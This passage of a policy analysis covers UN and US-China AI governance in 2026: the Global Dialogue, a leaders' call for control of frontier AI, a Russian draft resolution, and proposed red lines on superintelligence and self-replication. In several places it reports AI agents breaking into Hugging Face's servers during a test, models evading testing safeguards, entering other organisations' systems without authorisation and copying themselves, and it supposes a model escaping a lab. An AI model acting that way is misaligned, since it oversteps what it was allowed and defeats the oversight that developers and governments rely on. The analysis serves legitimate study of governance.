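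Governments did not negotiate the summary, so no state has to defend its contents. A diplomat can cite it to show that the co-chairs observed convergence, but not that the United States or China agreed. The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, could also record views that one government would have struck from a consensus text, so they did not need American or Chinese permission to list red lines as an area of convergence. They did not list them, which is fairly good evidence that they had not heard enough governments ask for them.

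### Why most governments put capacity first

In the consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The speeches followed the same pattern. On the second afternoon, 26 governments and the European Union spoke in the main ministerial session. More than twenty of them discussed capacity or the gap between countries, and none mentioned superintelligence, self-copying AI or red lines.

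The practical results were also mostly about capacity. UN agencies launched an improved online directory of more than 1,000 UN projects on AI, with a new page for training and fellowships. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a network to share AI expertise, and Guterres promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. The meeting produced nothing comparable for extreme risks.

Aneja and Gupta attribute this to the order of the themes, with opportunities and divides first, rather than to time on the programme. The organisers gave the safety and human rights sessions three hours each, at least as long as the other two. Aneja and Gupta think the order reflects a belief throughout the UN's digital work that more access to AI is good in itself.

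Most governments have more immediate reasons for their priorities. Malawi's minister described unreliable electricity, expensive data and low digital literacy, and said that countries like his must "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". Uganda's delegate said that Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A government with no frontier companies has no frontier development to halt, and its schools and clinics could use existing AI.

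Some governments also fear that safety rules will become another barrier. Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". A ban on superintelligence would not stop a clinic from using AI to read scans, but a treaty with a low limit on computing power could stop a poorer country from ever training its own large models. Governments that have just been promised help to catch up have reason to be wary of such a limit.

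Tallinn argued that the two agendas are one. He said most countries cannot assess the most capable systems and have no real say over them, but the risks still cross their borders. A ban also depends partly on capacity, since states need skilled staff to enforce it and to judge whether others are complying. This is a good reason to train inspectors, but a weaker reason for the general spending on connectivity and skills that most ministers wanted, which would do little by itself to stop a company in another country from building superintelligence.

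### The case for the meeting and the complaints about it

Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said that the UN's unparalleled advantage was "the legitimacy of its universality". The Dialogue gives small states a place to raise a subject that the developer states would rather leave to companies or bilateral talks. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several experts called the Dialogue the first genuine chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. They also thought that the Panel's report had widened the UN's attention from capacity to safety and security. Governments can raise an idea in Geneva and bring it back the following year with more support.

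This benefit is still mostly potential for red lines, because governments hardly used the opportunity. The Dialogue had no power to make decisions, although India's minister called it "a deciding forum". Other experts in the same discussion found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, without writing new rules.

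Aneja and Gupta's stronger complaint is that another place to describe harms adds little, because researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms that speakers discussed. They want the Dialogue to separate well-established harms from questions that still need discussion, and to set firm expectations for companies and governments on the established harms. That would help with surveillance or discrimination. Superintelligence would be among the questions that still need discussion, since nobody has built it and experts disagree about the danger.

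The Dialogue's yearly schedule is another weakness. Tallinn said that important developments in AI now come every quarter and would soon come every month and then every week, which makes a yearly meeting too slow. The Hugging Face break-in supports his point, because OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's servers in the same month as the Dialogue, and the forum will not meet again until ten months later.

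Universal membership did not guarantee that everyone could attend or speak. Linda Bonyo, who founded the African law and technology group Lawyers Hub, reported that visa refusals had kept some African participants away. The co-chairs also had to close the ministerial session before some governments on the speakers' list had spoken.

### The second meeting and a mandate to negotiate

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The UN describes the Dialogue as a yearly event, but Tanner and colleagues report that its current mandate covers no meetings after this one.

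Ryder does not expect a full agreement on governance by then, and said governments need to set the parameters first. Namibia's minister hoped for a "shared but flexible" framework that countries could adapt into national law. A strict worldwide prohibition would fit poorly with that flexibility, because it works only if every state applies it unchanged.

The mandate already allows the new co-chairs to propose a red line as one of the "common understandings" they are to seek, but they would have to win over governments that showed little interest in the idea in Geneva. A sentence condemning the deliberate release of self-spreading AI would probably have a better chance than one against superintelligence.

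For the Dialogue to negotiate a treaty, the Assembly would have to pass a new resolution that:

- extends the Dialogue beyond 2027
- names the subject and asks for a treaty text
- allows work on military AI
- settles who may propose wording and whether a majority can adopt it
- provides money for staff and technical advisers
- allows much longer sessions.

Lack of time alone would rule out negotiations in the Dialogue's present format. It meets for at most two days a year, and if each of the UN's 193 members spoke for three minutes on one clause, a single round would take almost ten hours.

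These changes would also put at risk a strength of the Dialogue, which is that companies and campaigners speak alongside ministers. Governments usually want some private sessions when they negotiate binding obligations. The Assembly could avoid the problem by setting up a separate negotiating committee and keeping the Dialogue as an open meeting where companies and campaigners comment on the committee's drafts.

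## The General Assembly in autumn 2026

The Assembly opened its 81st session in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. In the general debate, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders and ministers, 128 of 194 delegations discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Four years earlier, only five had mentioned it. In 2026, it came up more often than climate change or human rights.

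Speeches show that governments are paying attention to AI, but signatures and votes are better evidence of whether they would accept limits on it. In September the leaders of 20 countries signed a call to keep frontier AI under human control. In November a committee of all UN member states voted on a Russian draft resolution about the UN's work on AI. Several governments whose leaders had signed the call voted against the draft.

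### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland led the call, which came out on 21 September. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in. They said AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and made three requests:

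- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
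- UN member states should build on the arrangements they already have and look into founding an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Reports differ on how many countries signed the call. The launch page, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute reported 22 countries. Counting Finland twice would give 21 countries, and also counting the Commission as a country would give 22. Later signatures could also explain the higher counts,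 since the call stayed open for endorsement.

Eleven of the 20 countries are European. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group extends beyond Western countries, but it makes up only about a tenth of the UN's membership and includes no Latin American country.

Neither developer state signed at launch, and Stanciuc noted that Britain, France, Japan and India did not either. But a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition. French president Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls on AI that same week, and British prime minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

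The leaders' call contains no ban. A company could comply and still build superintelligence, as long as it tested the system before deployment and let outsiders evaluate it. Testing before deployment also comes late for both dangers that campaigners want to prevent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that only required more testing would not have stopped them, though a rule on how securely companies must run such tests might have.

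The request to companies is also a little odd, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. Governments would have to require it by law, and the signatories did not promise to do so.

### An institution that convenes states

The request for an international institution matters most for the two proposed limits, because such a body could carry out many of the tasks a prohibition requires. It could define which abilities are dangerous, help states check on each other, and convene governments when AI reaches an agreed level.

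Under this scheme, states would meet after a system had crossed a threshold, whereas a red line is a level that nobody may reach. The leaders did not say what the meeting should decide. For superintelligence, the meeting would be useful only if the threshold were set well below the dangerous level, for example at the point where AI does most of a company's research without human direction. For autonomous replication, a meeting called after copies had begun to spread might come too late to contain them. A threshold based on laboratory tests would give more warning, but models have already copied themselves in laboratories, so states might have to meet on the institution's first day.

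The wording commits governments to very little. They are to "explore creating" the institution, and it would "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors or just publishing a manual. The request is also addressed to UN member states rather than to the Assembly, so members could build the institution inside the UN, attach it to an existing agency, or found it among themselves by treaty.

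Even an institution created by the Assembly would need the consent of the two developer states to enter their data centres. The signatories could still usefully start without them, because an institution with agreed definitions and trained evaluators would make a later treaty much quicker to write. States could add a prohibition once they wanted one. The danger is that governments treat the institution as a substitute for the prohibition.

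### Guterres and the company leaders

In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI and again warned against killer robots. That month he also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks.

Pacing and risk management both assume that development continues. A framework based on them usually ranks dangers and matches safeguards to them. It could ban some systems outright, but it does not have to. Guterres's proposal was therefore closer to OpenAI's idea of limits that loosen as safety improves than to the Statement on Superintelligence. He could not put it to a vote himself, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so the proposal now depends on governments willing to sponsor it and on his successor.

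The next day three company leaders briefed the Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. According to the summary that accompanies Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Altman specifically wanted countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI, but none of these requests is for a prohibition.

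Common tests and incident reports also appear in the leaders' call, so 20 governments and three prominent companies support the same two measures. They are probably the easiest place to begin an international agreement. They also appeal to companies because a common standard binds their competitors too. Limits on what companies may build or publish would hurt them much more. Hugging Face, for instance, hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models, so a rule against releasing weights that make replication possible would affect its main business.

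The Security Council is the only UN body that could make such standards binding on every state, but a briefing does not commit it to anything. It has continued to hear from companies. In November the Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told it that attackers typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack, EconoTimes reported. That speed supports the complaint that yearly UN meetings are too slow.

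### The Future of Life Institute's criticism

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Statement on Superintelligence, was pleased by the week's speeches but not satisfied. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, and said that the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions". He wanted every country to introduce four measures immediately:

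- licences that oblige companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe, both before they develop it and before they release it
- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves
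- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

The licence contrasts most clearly with the leaders' call, because a company would need permission before it started to build. The halt comes closest to a red line. Aguirre did not ask the Assembly for any of these measures. All four are national laws, which governments can pass without waiting for each other.

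This approach gives some power to countries without frontier companies. A large market such as the European Union would not need American or Chinese consent to bar products from a company pursuing recursive self-improvement. The threat would be less likely to deter a company that expected superintelligence to be worth more than its European sales, and it would not deter a military laboratory. The work could also continue in countries without such laws, which is the main reason campaigners want a worldwide rule.

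The criticism describes the call fairly, since the call would not stop anyone from building anything. It is more debatable as political advice, because a text that demanded a halt would probably have attracted fewer than 20 countries. The organisers of the Global Call had made a similar compromise when they left out human extinction to keep the support of heads of state.

### The Russian draft in the Second Committee

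In November the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, took up a Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its stated purpose was to review the two bodies' first year and confirm member states' support for them, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

The draft has 13 paragraphs and covers only non-military AI. It affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI. It stresses technology transfer, help for developing countries, cultural and linguistic diversity, and "digital sovereignty", which usually means a state's control over its own data and networks. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that the draft says AI should not be the exclusive privilege of a few countries or companies. Kommersant noted that another paragraph says human rights must be respected throughout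 the life of an AI system.

None of these reported provisions would limit what anyone may build, and some of the draft's themes work against such limits. A state that insists on digital sovereignty can use it to argue against foreign inspectors in its data centres. Technology transfer spreads the ability to build advanced AI to more countries, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to restrict that ability everywhere.

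The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The UN's press release listed 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes, while Russian media reported 42.

The opponents gave these reasons:

- The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive discussions had taken place.
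- Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said other delegations had accused Russia during the talks of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Dialogue's co-chairs' summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. The United States may have been making the last of these complaints when it referred to favoured technologies. Chumakov said Russia had removed the most contentious passages. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported that after the vote he accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions, and said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without taking orders from a handful of states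 and corporations.

Each side's account serves its own interests. The Western objection to the process has some merit, because the co-chairs of the next Dialogue are already responsible for consulting governments under the 2025 mandate, and a separate text on the same subject could pre-empt them. But procedure is also a convenient reason, particularly for the country that has most of the world's AI, to reject a text that criticises the concentration of AI in a few countries.

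China, Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper. Mexico also voted in favour, but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue, a reservation close to the European objection. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

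The draft should also pass in the December plenary if governments vote the same way and the Assembly treats it as a text on development, not security.

### Why the vote does not measure support for limits

| Government | The September call, at launch | The November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Signed | Against |
| Canada and Australia | Signed | Against |
| Ireland | Signed | Against, speaking for the EU |
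| United States | Did not sign | Against |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Against |
| Japan | Did not sign | Against |
| China | Did not sign | For |
| India | Did not sign | For |
| Mexico | Did not sign | For, with a reservation |
| Zambia | Did not sign | Abstained |

The November vote is a poor measure of support for controlling frontier AI. By that measure, North Korea would be among the strongest supporters and Norway among the opponents, even though Norway and Finland had led the call for an international institution two months earlier. Ireland, another signatory of that call, objected on behalf of an organisation to which seven other signatories belong, including Finland.

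Norway and the United States both voted against the draft, but they disagree about the UN's role. Norway wants members to explore an international body for frontier AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it in his speech that September. The 57 votes against include both positions, and the 79 votes in favour are just as mixed. A government could support the draft because it wants money for computing centres, because it wants the UN to have more influence over AI, or because it dislikes American technology companies. None of these reasons implies that it would accept a ban on superintelligence, and some governments that hope to build advanced AI might strongly oppose one.

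In February, the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with American allies in the majority. In November, many of those allies voted against a text whose stated purpose was to support the Panel. They objected to the draft and the way Russia had brought it forward, not to the Panel itself.

Spain is a consistent example of such a government. It helped negotiate the resolution that created the Panel. According to the United Nations, Spain's representative said after the February vote that AI makes countries so interdependent that none can build the necessary rules alone. Spain's prime minister then signed the September call, and Ireland also spoke for Spain when it objected in November.

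The sponsors probably mattered too. Many European governments avoid supporting Russian initiatives while Russia is at war with Ukraine, and the co-sponsors gave them no reason to make an exception. This is an inference, since none of the opponents cited it in the reported explanations.

An American vote against a text is especially weak evidence about that text, because the United States now opposes so many. In the same meeting it voted against a draft on international trade, which passed by 134 votes to 3, and one on sand and dust storms, which passed by 179 to 3. It objected to the second draft's mention of meetings in Tehran. It had also opposed several of the 12 development drafts that the committee approved earlier that week, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

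The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025) explains that US votes against a group of social and human rights texts "did not signal an argument over the merits of certain noble causes". The United States was rejecting what the Mission called a performative exercise. The statement was not about AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a symbolic resolution on AI red lines.

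### The consensus resolutions of 2024

The Assembly had already agreed on texts with similar themes in 2024. On 21 March that year, it adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote. The resolution, led by the United States, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and wider access to its benefits. More than 120 states backed it, according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Morning Star put the number of co-sponsors at 123, including China.

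China led the next resolution, which the Assembly adopted in July 2024 with American backing. The UN General Assembly's draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), had 28 original sponsors. Norway, Finland, Canada, Germany and Russia seem to have joined later, judging from a United Nations list of countries.

China's 2024 resolution had much in common with the Russian draft of 2026. In the Chinese text, the UN General Assembly recognised that the UN system has "an important role to play" in building AI capacity, and called for developing countries to take a meaningful part in AI governance. Zambia, an original sponsor of China's resolution, abstained on the Russian draft. Norway, which appears to have co-sponsored China's resolution, opposed the Russian draft.

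The change is partly in the wording, because the 2024 text gave the UN an important role in training and capacity-building, which is much less than the central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI proposed in 2026. The UN also had no Panel or Dialogue in 2024, so a general text could not interfere with their mandates. The rest of the change is political. In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's resolutions, and other governments could join both without taking sides. In 2026 the United States opposed the Russian text and China voted for it.

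The 2024 agreement is no better evidence of support for limits than the 2026 split. States could join both 2024 resolutions without giving up any kind of AI system, and consensus was easy because the texts mostly promised wider benefits. The resolutions show that states can agree on general principles for AI, but a ban would require the two developer states to give up something they value.

The Assembly still adopts modest texts on AI. On 31 August 2026 it adopted a resolution, proposed by Tajikistan, that makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence starting in 2027, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026).

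### Votes on military AI

In autumn 2024, the First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a text on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations. Both sponsored the 2026 draft, which leaves out military AI.

The United States supported the military text in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025, which shows how quickly a change of government can reverse a vote. It said the newer text risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This objection is a much better guide to the prospects of a red line than the American vote of November 2026, because it applies to any central control.

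In December 2025 the Assembly also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. This was closer to a test of opinion on limits, since the Global Call gives a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions as an example of a red line. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, all nuclear-armed, were among the nine opponents.

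The text won well over two thirds of the votes cast, and more states supported it than supported the Russian draft a year later. The vote suggests that a text on a specific danger can win a large majority. But many of the opponents were states with the technology in question, and a resolution against superintelligence could easily divide the Assembly in the same way.

### A vote that would tell governments more

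A better test would be a draft that states one limit in its own paragraph and is sponsored by countries from several political blocs. Delegations can, and often do, request separate votes on parts of a draft. In autumn 2025 the First Committee dealt with 63 drafts, and delegations requested 160 votes on whole proposals or parts of them, according to the United Nations. A separate vote on a sentence such as "no state shall permit the development of AI that humans cannot shut down" would show which states accept the limit, whatever they think of the sponsors or the rest of the text.

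Campaigners might not want such a vote yet. A heavy defeat would be on the record for years, and a narrow victory without the support of either developer state would show how little the rule could achieve at first. Sponsors could begin with something easier, such as a resolution to start formal work on the institution the September signatories proposed.

If 136 states voted for or against that resolution, as many as in November, it would need 69 votes to pass by a simple majority. The 20 countries that signed at launch would have to win over 49 others, or 71 if the Assembly treated the resolution as a question of peace and security, which requires a two-thirds majority. Many of those votes would have to come from governments that supported the Russian draft, and in 2026 those governments mainly asked for technology, training and money.

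## The United States and China

The two countries most likely to build superintelligence disagree about the UN's role. The US government rejects international control of AI. The Chinese government wants the UN to have a larger role, but its main published plans set no limit on what Chinese companies may build. The two governments have also begun to discuss AI directly, without the other 191 UN members.

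### How concentrated frontier AI is

According to the Panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate in *Access is Not Safety* that Europe's working AI capacity is roughly a tenth of the American total, and they expect a substantial gap to last through 2030. Europe would have about 7.5% if that ratio held for the Panel's figures. The two estimates may not count the same machines, but both put Europe well behind the United States.

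The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest models available to the public. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lead in open-weight models.

A count by location credits a data centre in the Gulf to its host country, even if an American company runs it on American-designed chips. It also credits computers in Southeast Asia to their host country when a Chinese company rents them. Location matters most to an inspector, who needs the host's permission to enter, while ownership matters more to a government that wants to regulate the company.

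Shares of computing power are also a poor guide to where people can run a model, since someone in Brazil can download and run an open-weight model trained in China. This matters more for a limit on replication than for a ban on training superintelligence.

The lag between leaders and followers in AI is the hardest figure to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute and the MIRI researchers estimate that the closest followers are four to six months behind, and that the next competitor after the United States and China is perhaps a couple of years behind. An agreement between those two countries would therefore provide a useful delay, but other states would have to join before the delay ended.

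### The US rejection of international control

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change, and said that whoever masters the technology first wins.

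Trump acknowledged some risks. He said "we have to be careful" and, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that every major new technology brings challenges. He objects mainly to other countries having a say in how the United States handles these risks.

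The United States held this policy before the speech. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 he led the US delegation to an AI summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarised part of his message there as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". The United States voted against the Panel's members the same month. Since American officials have taken this position in several settings over a year, better drafting of UN texts is unlikely to win them over. A new president might change the policy, as happened in the other direction with the texts on military AI.

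"Sovereignty" here means that allies would run their own advanced AI, which the United States offers to help supply. A state could cite either this idea or the "digital sovereignty" in Russia's November draft as grounds to refuse foreign inspectors.

The US government accepts some international work on AI, mostly in smaller groups. Under the US presidency, the G20 produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with AI's promise for productivity and industry. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries with advanced technology companies that works on reliable supply chains, as The National (2026) reported. A small coalition would therefore fit US practice better than an Assembly treaty, but the administration has so far used such groups mainly to expand and speed up AI development.

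The administration is also willing to control AI companies itself. On 2 June, Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos 5 model. Ten days later, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and Europeans had no access until 1 July. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump has claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. If a president supported a limit on frontier AI, the government would already have some practice in enforcing one at home, although the Mythos order restricted access to a finished model, not the training of a new one.

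### The White House Accord

A week after the speech, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

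1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
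4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

These terms don't stop a signatory from building superintelligence in the older sense of the word. The clause on hacking does cover part of autonomous replication. It commits the companies to preventing a model from breaking into a stranger's computer to run a copy of itself, but it might not cover a model that rented a server with money it had earned. The clause responds to real incidents. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their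 own.

The audits could be the most useful part for a future treaty. They would give each company an externally checked record of its controls, which an international inspector would want as a starting point. The auditors currently report to the company's own board. If the US government let foreign evaluators see the reports, other states could begin checking on American developers without a new inspectorate.

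The accord binds six companies, even morally, and no Chinese one. An American start-up outside the group has promised nothing.

### What American company leaders asked for

Some of the people who signed the accord had asked for more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him publicly. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. The day after Trump's speech, Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for international cooperation, at a session France had organised on malicious use and loss of control of advanced models.

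The contrast between Trump and the company leaders is easy to overstate. The leaders wanted common standards and a slower pace, neither of which requires UN authority over American companies. They also readily signed a voluntary accord a week later. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

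Commercial interest does not fully explain the companies' position. A shared slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors, which is a reason to suspect their motives. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a promise to slow down is unlikely to attract investors. Its leaked prospectus reportedly set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most prospectuses contain alarming warnings, but they rarely mention risks to humanity.

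These statements weaken the argument that the industry could not tolerate an American limit, but only a commitment from China could address Trump's own argument, that a country which holds back will lose to one that does not.

### China's support for the UN

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that stop other countries from developing AI, an objection aimed mainly at US limits on chip exports.

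China followed with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI and supports the Panel and the Dialogue. Premier Li Qiang also used the conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. It would be a separate intergovernmental body focused on spreading the benefits of AI, so China, too, has been developing options outside the UN.

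Chinese officials have been more explicit about loss of control than their American counterparts. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that lists the possibility that AI will one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. This is close to the danger the proposed replication limit addresses. Xi made the more general point that the technology must develop under human control during his visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

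China's votes fit this policy. The country led one of the Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, voted to appoint the Panel's members and supported the Russian draft in November. None of those texts required Chinese companies to stop any of their activities.

### Whether China would accept a binding limit

China gives up little by supporting the UN. General Assembly resolutions do not bind it, many developing countries in the Assembly share its priorities, and its support makes the United States look isolated. A government could vote for every UN text on AI for these reasons alone and still refuse inspections.

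The principle of human control does not clearly rule out superintelligence either, since a company could build a superintelligent system and say that people control it. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan bans any kind of AI system. China also did not sign the leaders' call of September 2026, though this is weak evidence of its position.

Because China trails the United States in AI, it could either oppose the treaty or support it. If all training above a fixed limit stopped, the United States would still have about five times as much computing power as China, and Chinese leaders might see the treaty as a way to make the American lead permanent. They might equally see it as the only way to stop that lead from becoming decisive. China has also objected for years to chip restrictions, which the MIRI draft would require, though it might view them differently if they applied to both sides.

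A limit on replication looks easier than one on superintelligence. The danger is already in the 2024 framework, and the Chinese government regulates its AI companies closely, requiring security assessments of many public chatbots before launch. It could probably enforce a rule against deliberately releasing self-spreading AI, but it would be more likely to resist a rule against publishing the weights of capable models.

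Other governments can therefore learn from China's statements about the UN where it would like to negotiate, but very little about what it would sign. China would give much better evidence of that by proposing a draft that named a forbidden capability, offering to let foreign evaluators test a Chinese model, or supporting a separate vote on a paragraph that set a limit.

### What the two governments have agreed directly

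The two countries' clearest shared limit on AI dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no verification. Still, both developer states accepted it, and it concerns one of the Global Call's examples of a red line.

Trump and Xi took up AI again in 2026. Officials prepared the ground in economic and trade talks, where the two teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) put it. The leaders then met in Washington in late September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports two results:

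- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November
- a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

Neither result limits what a company may build. The two governments also used different terms for the subject. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), whereas Xinhua's announcement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

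On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said how serious an incident must be before it warns the other.

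Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a definition. He uses the word for all AI, so it is hard to know what they talked about. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

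The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. It is also weaker, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved" but has little control.

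The United States appears willing to discuss limits with China that it will not discuss with the whole UN. In December 2025 the Trump administration voted against an Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Less than a year later, it accepted a principle about humans and military AI in a private meeting with Xi. The comparison is imperfect because the two texts differ, and an oral understanding commits a government to less than a resolution with reporting and follow-up might. The bilateral talks can also cover armed forces, which the Panel and the Dialogue cannot.

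An incident channel could help with autonomous replication even without a treaty. If a model escaped from a laboratory in California and began to run on Chinese servers, a warning within hours would help Chinese engineers remove the copies and reassure their government that the escape was not an attack. But a channel between the two capitals would not warn India or Finland, where copies could run just as well. Guterres asked the leading AI countries in September to share information about emerging safety risks. A UN body could pass such warnings on to every member if the two governments agreed to send them.

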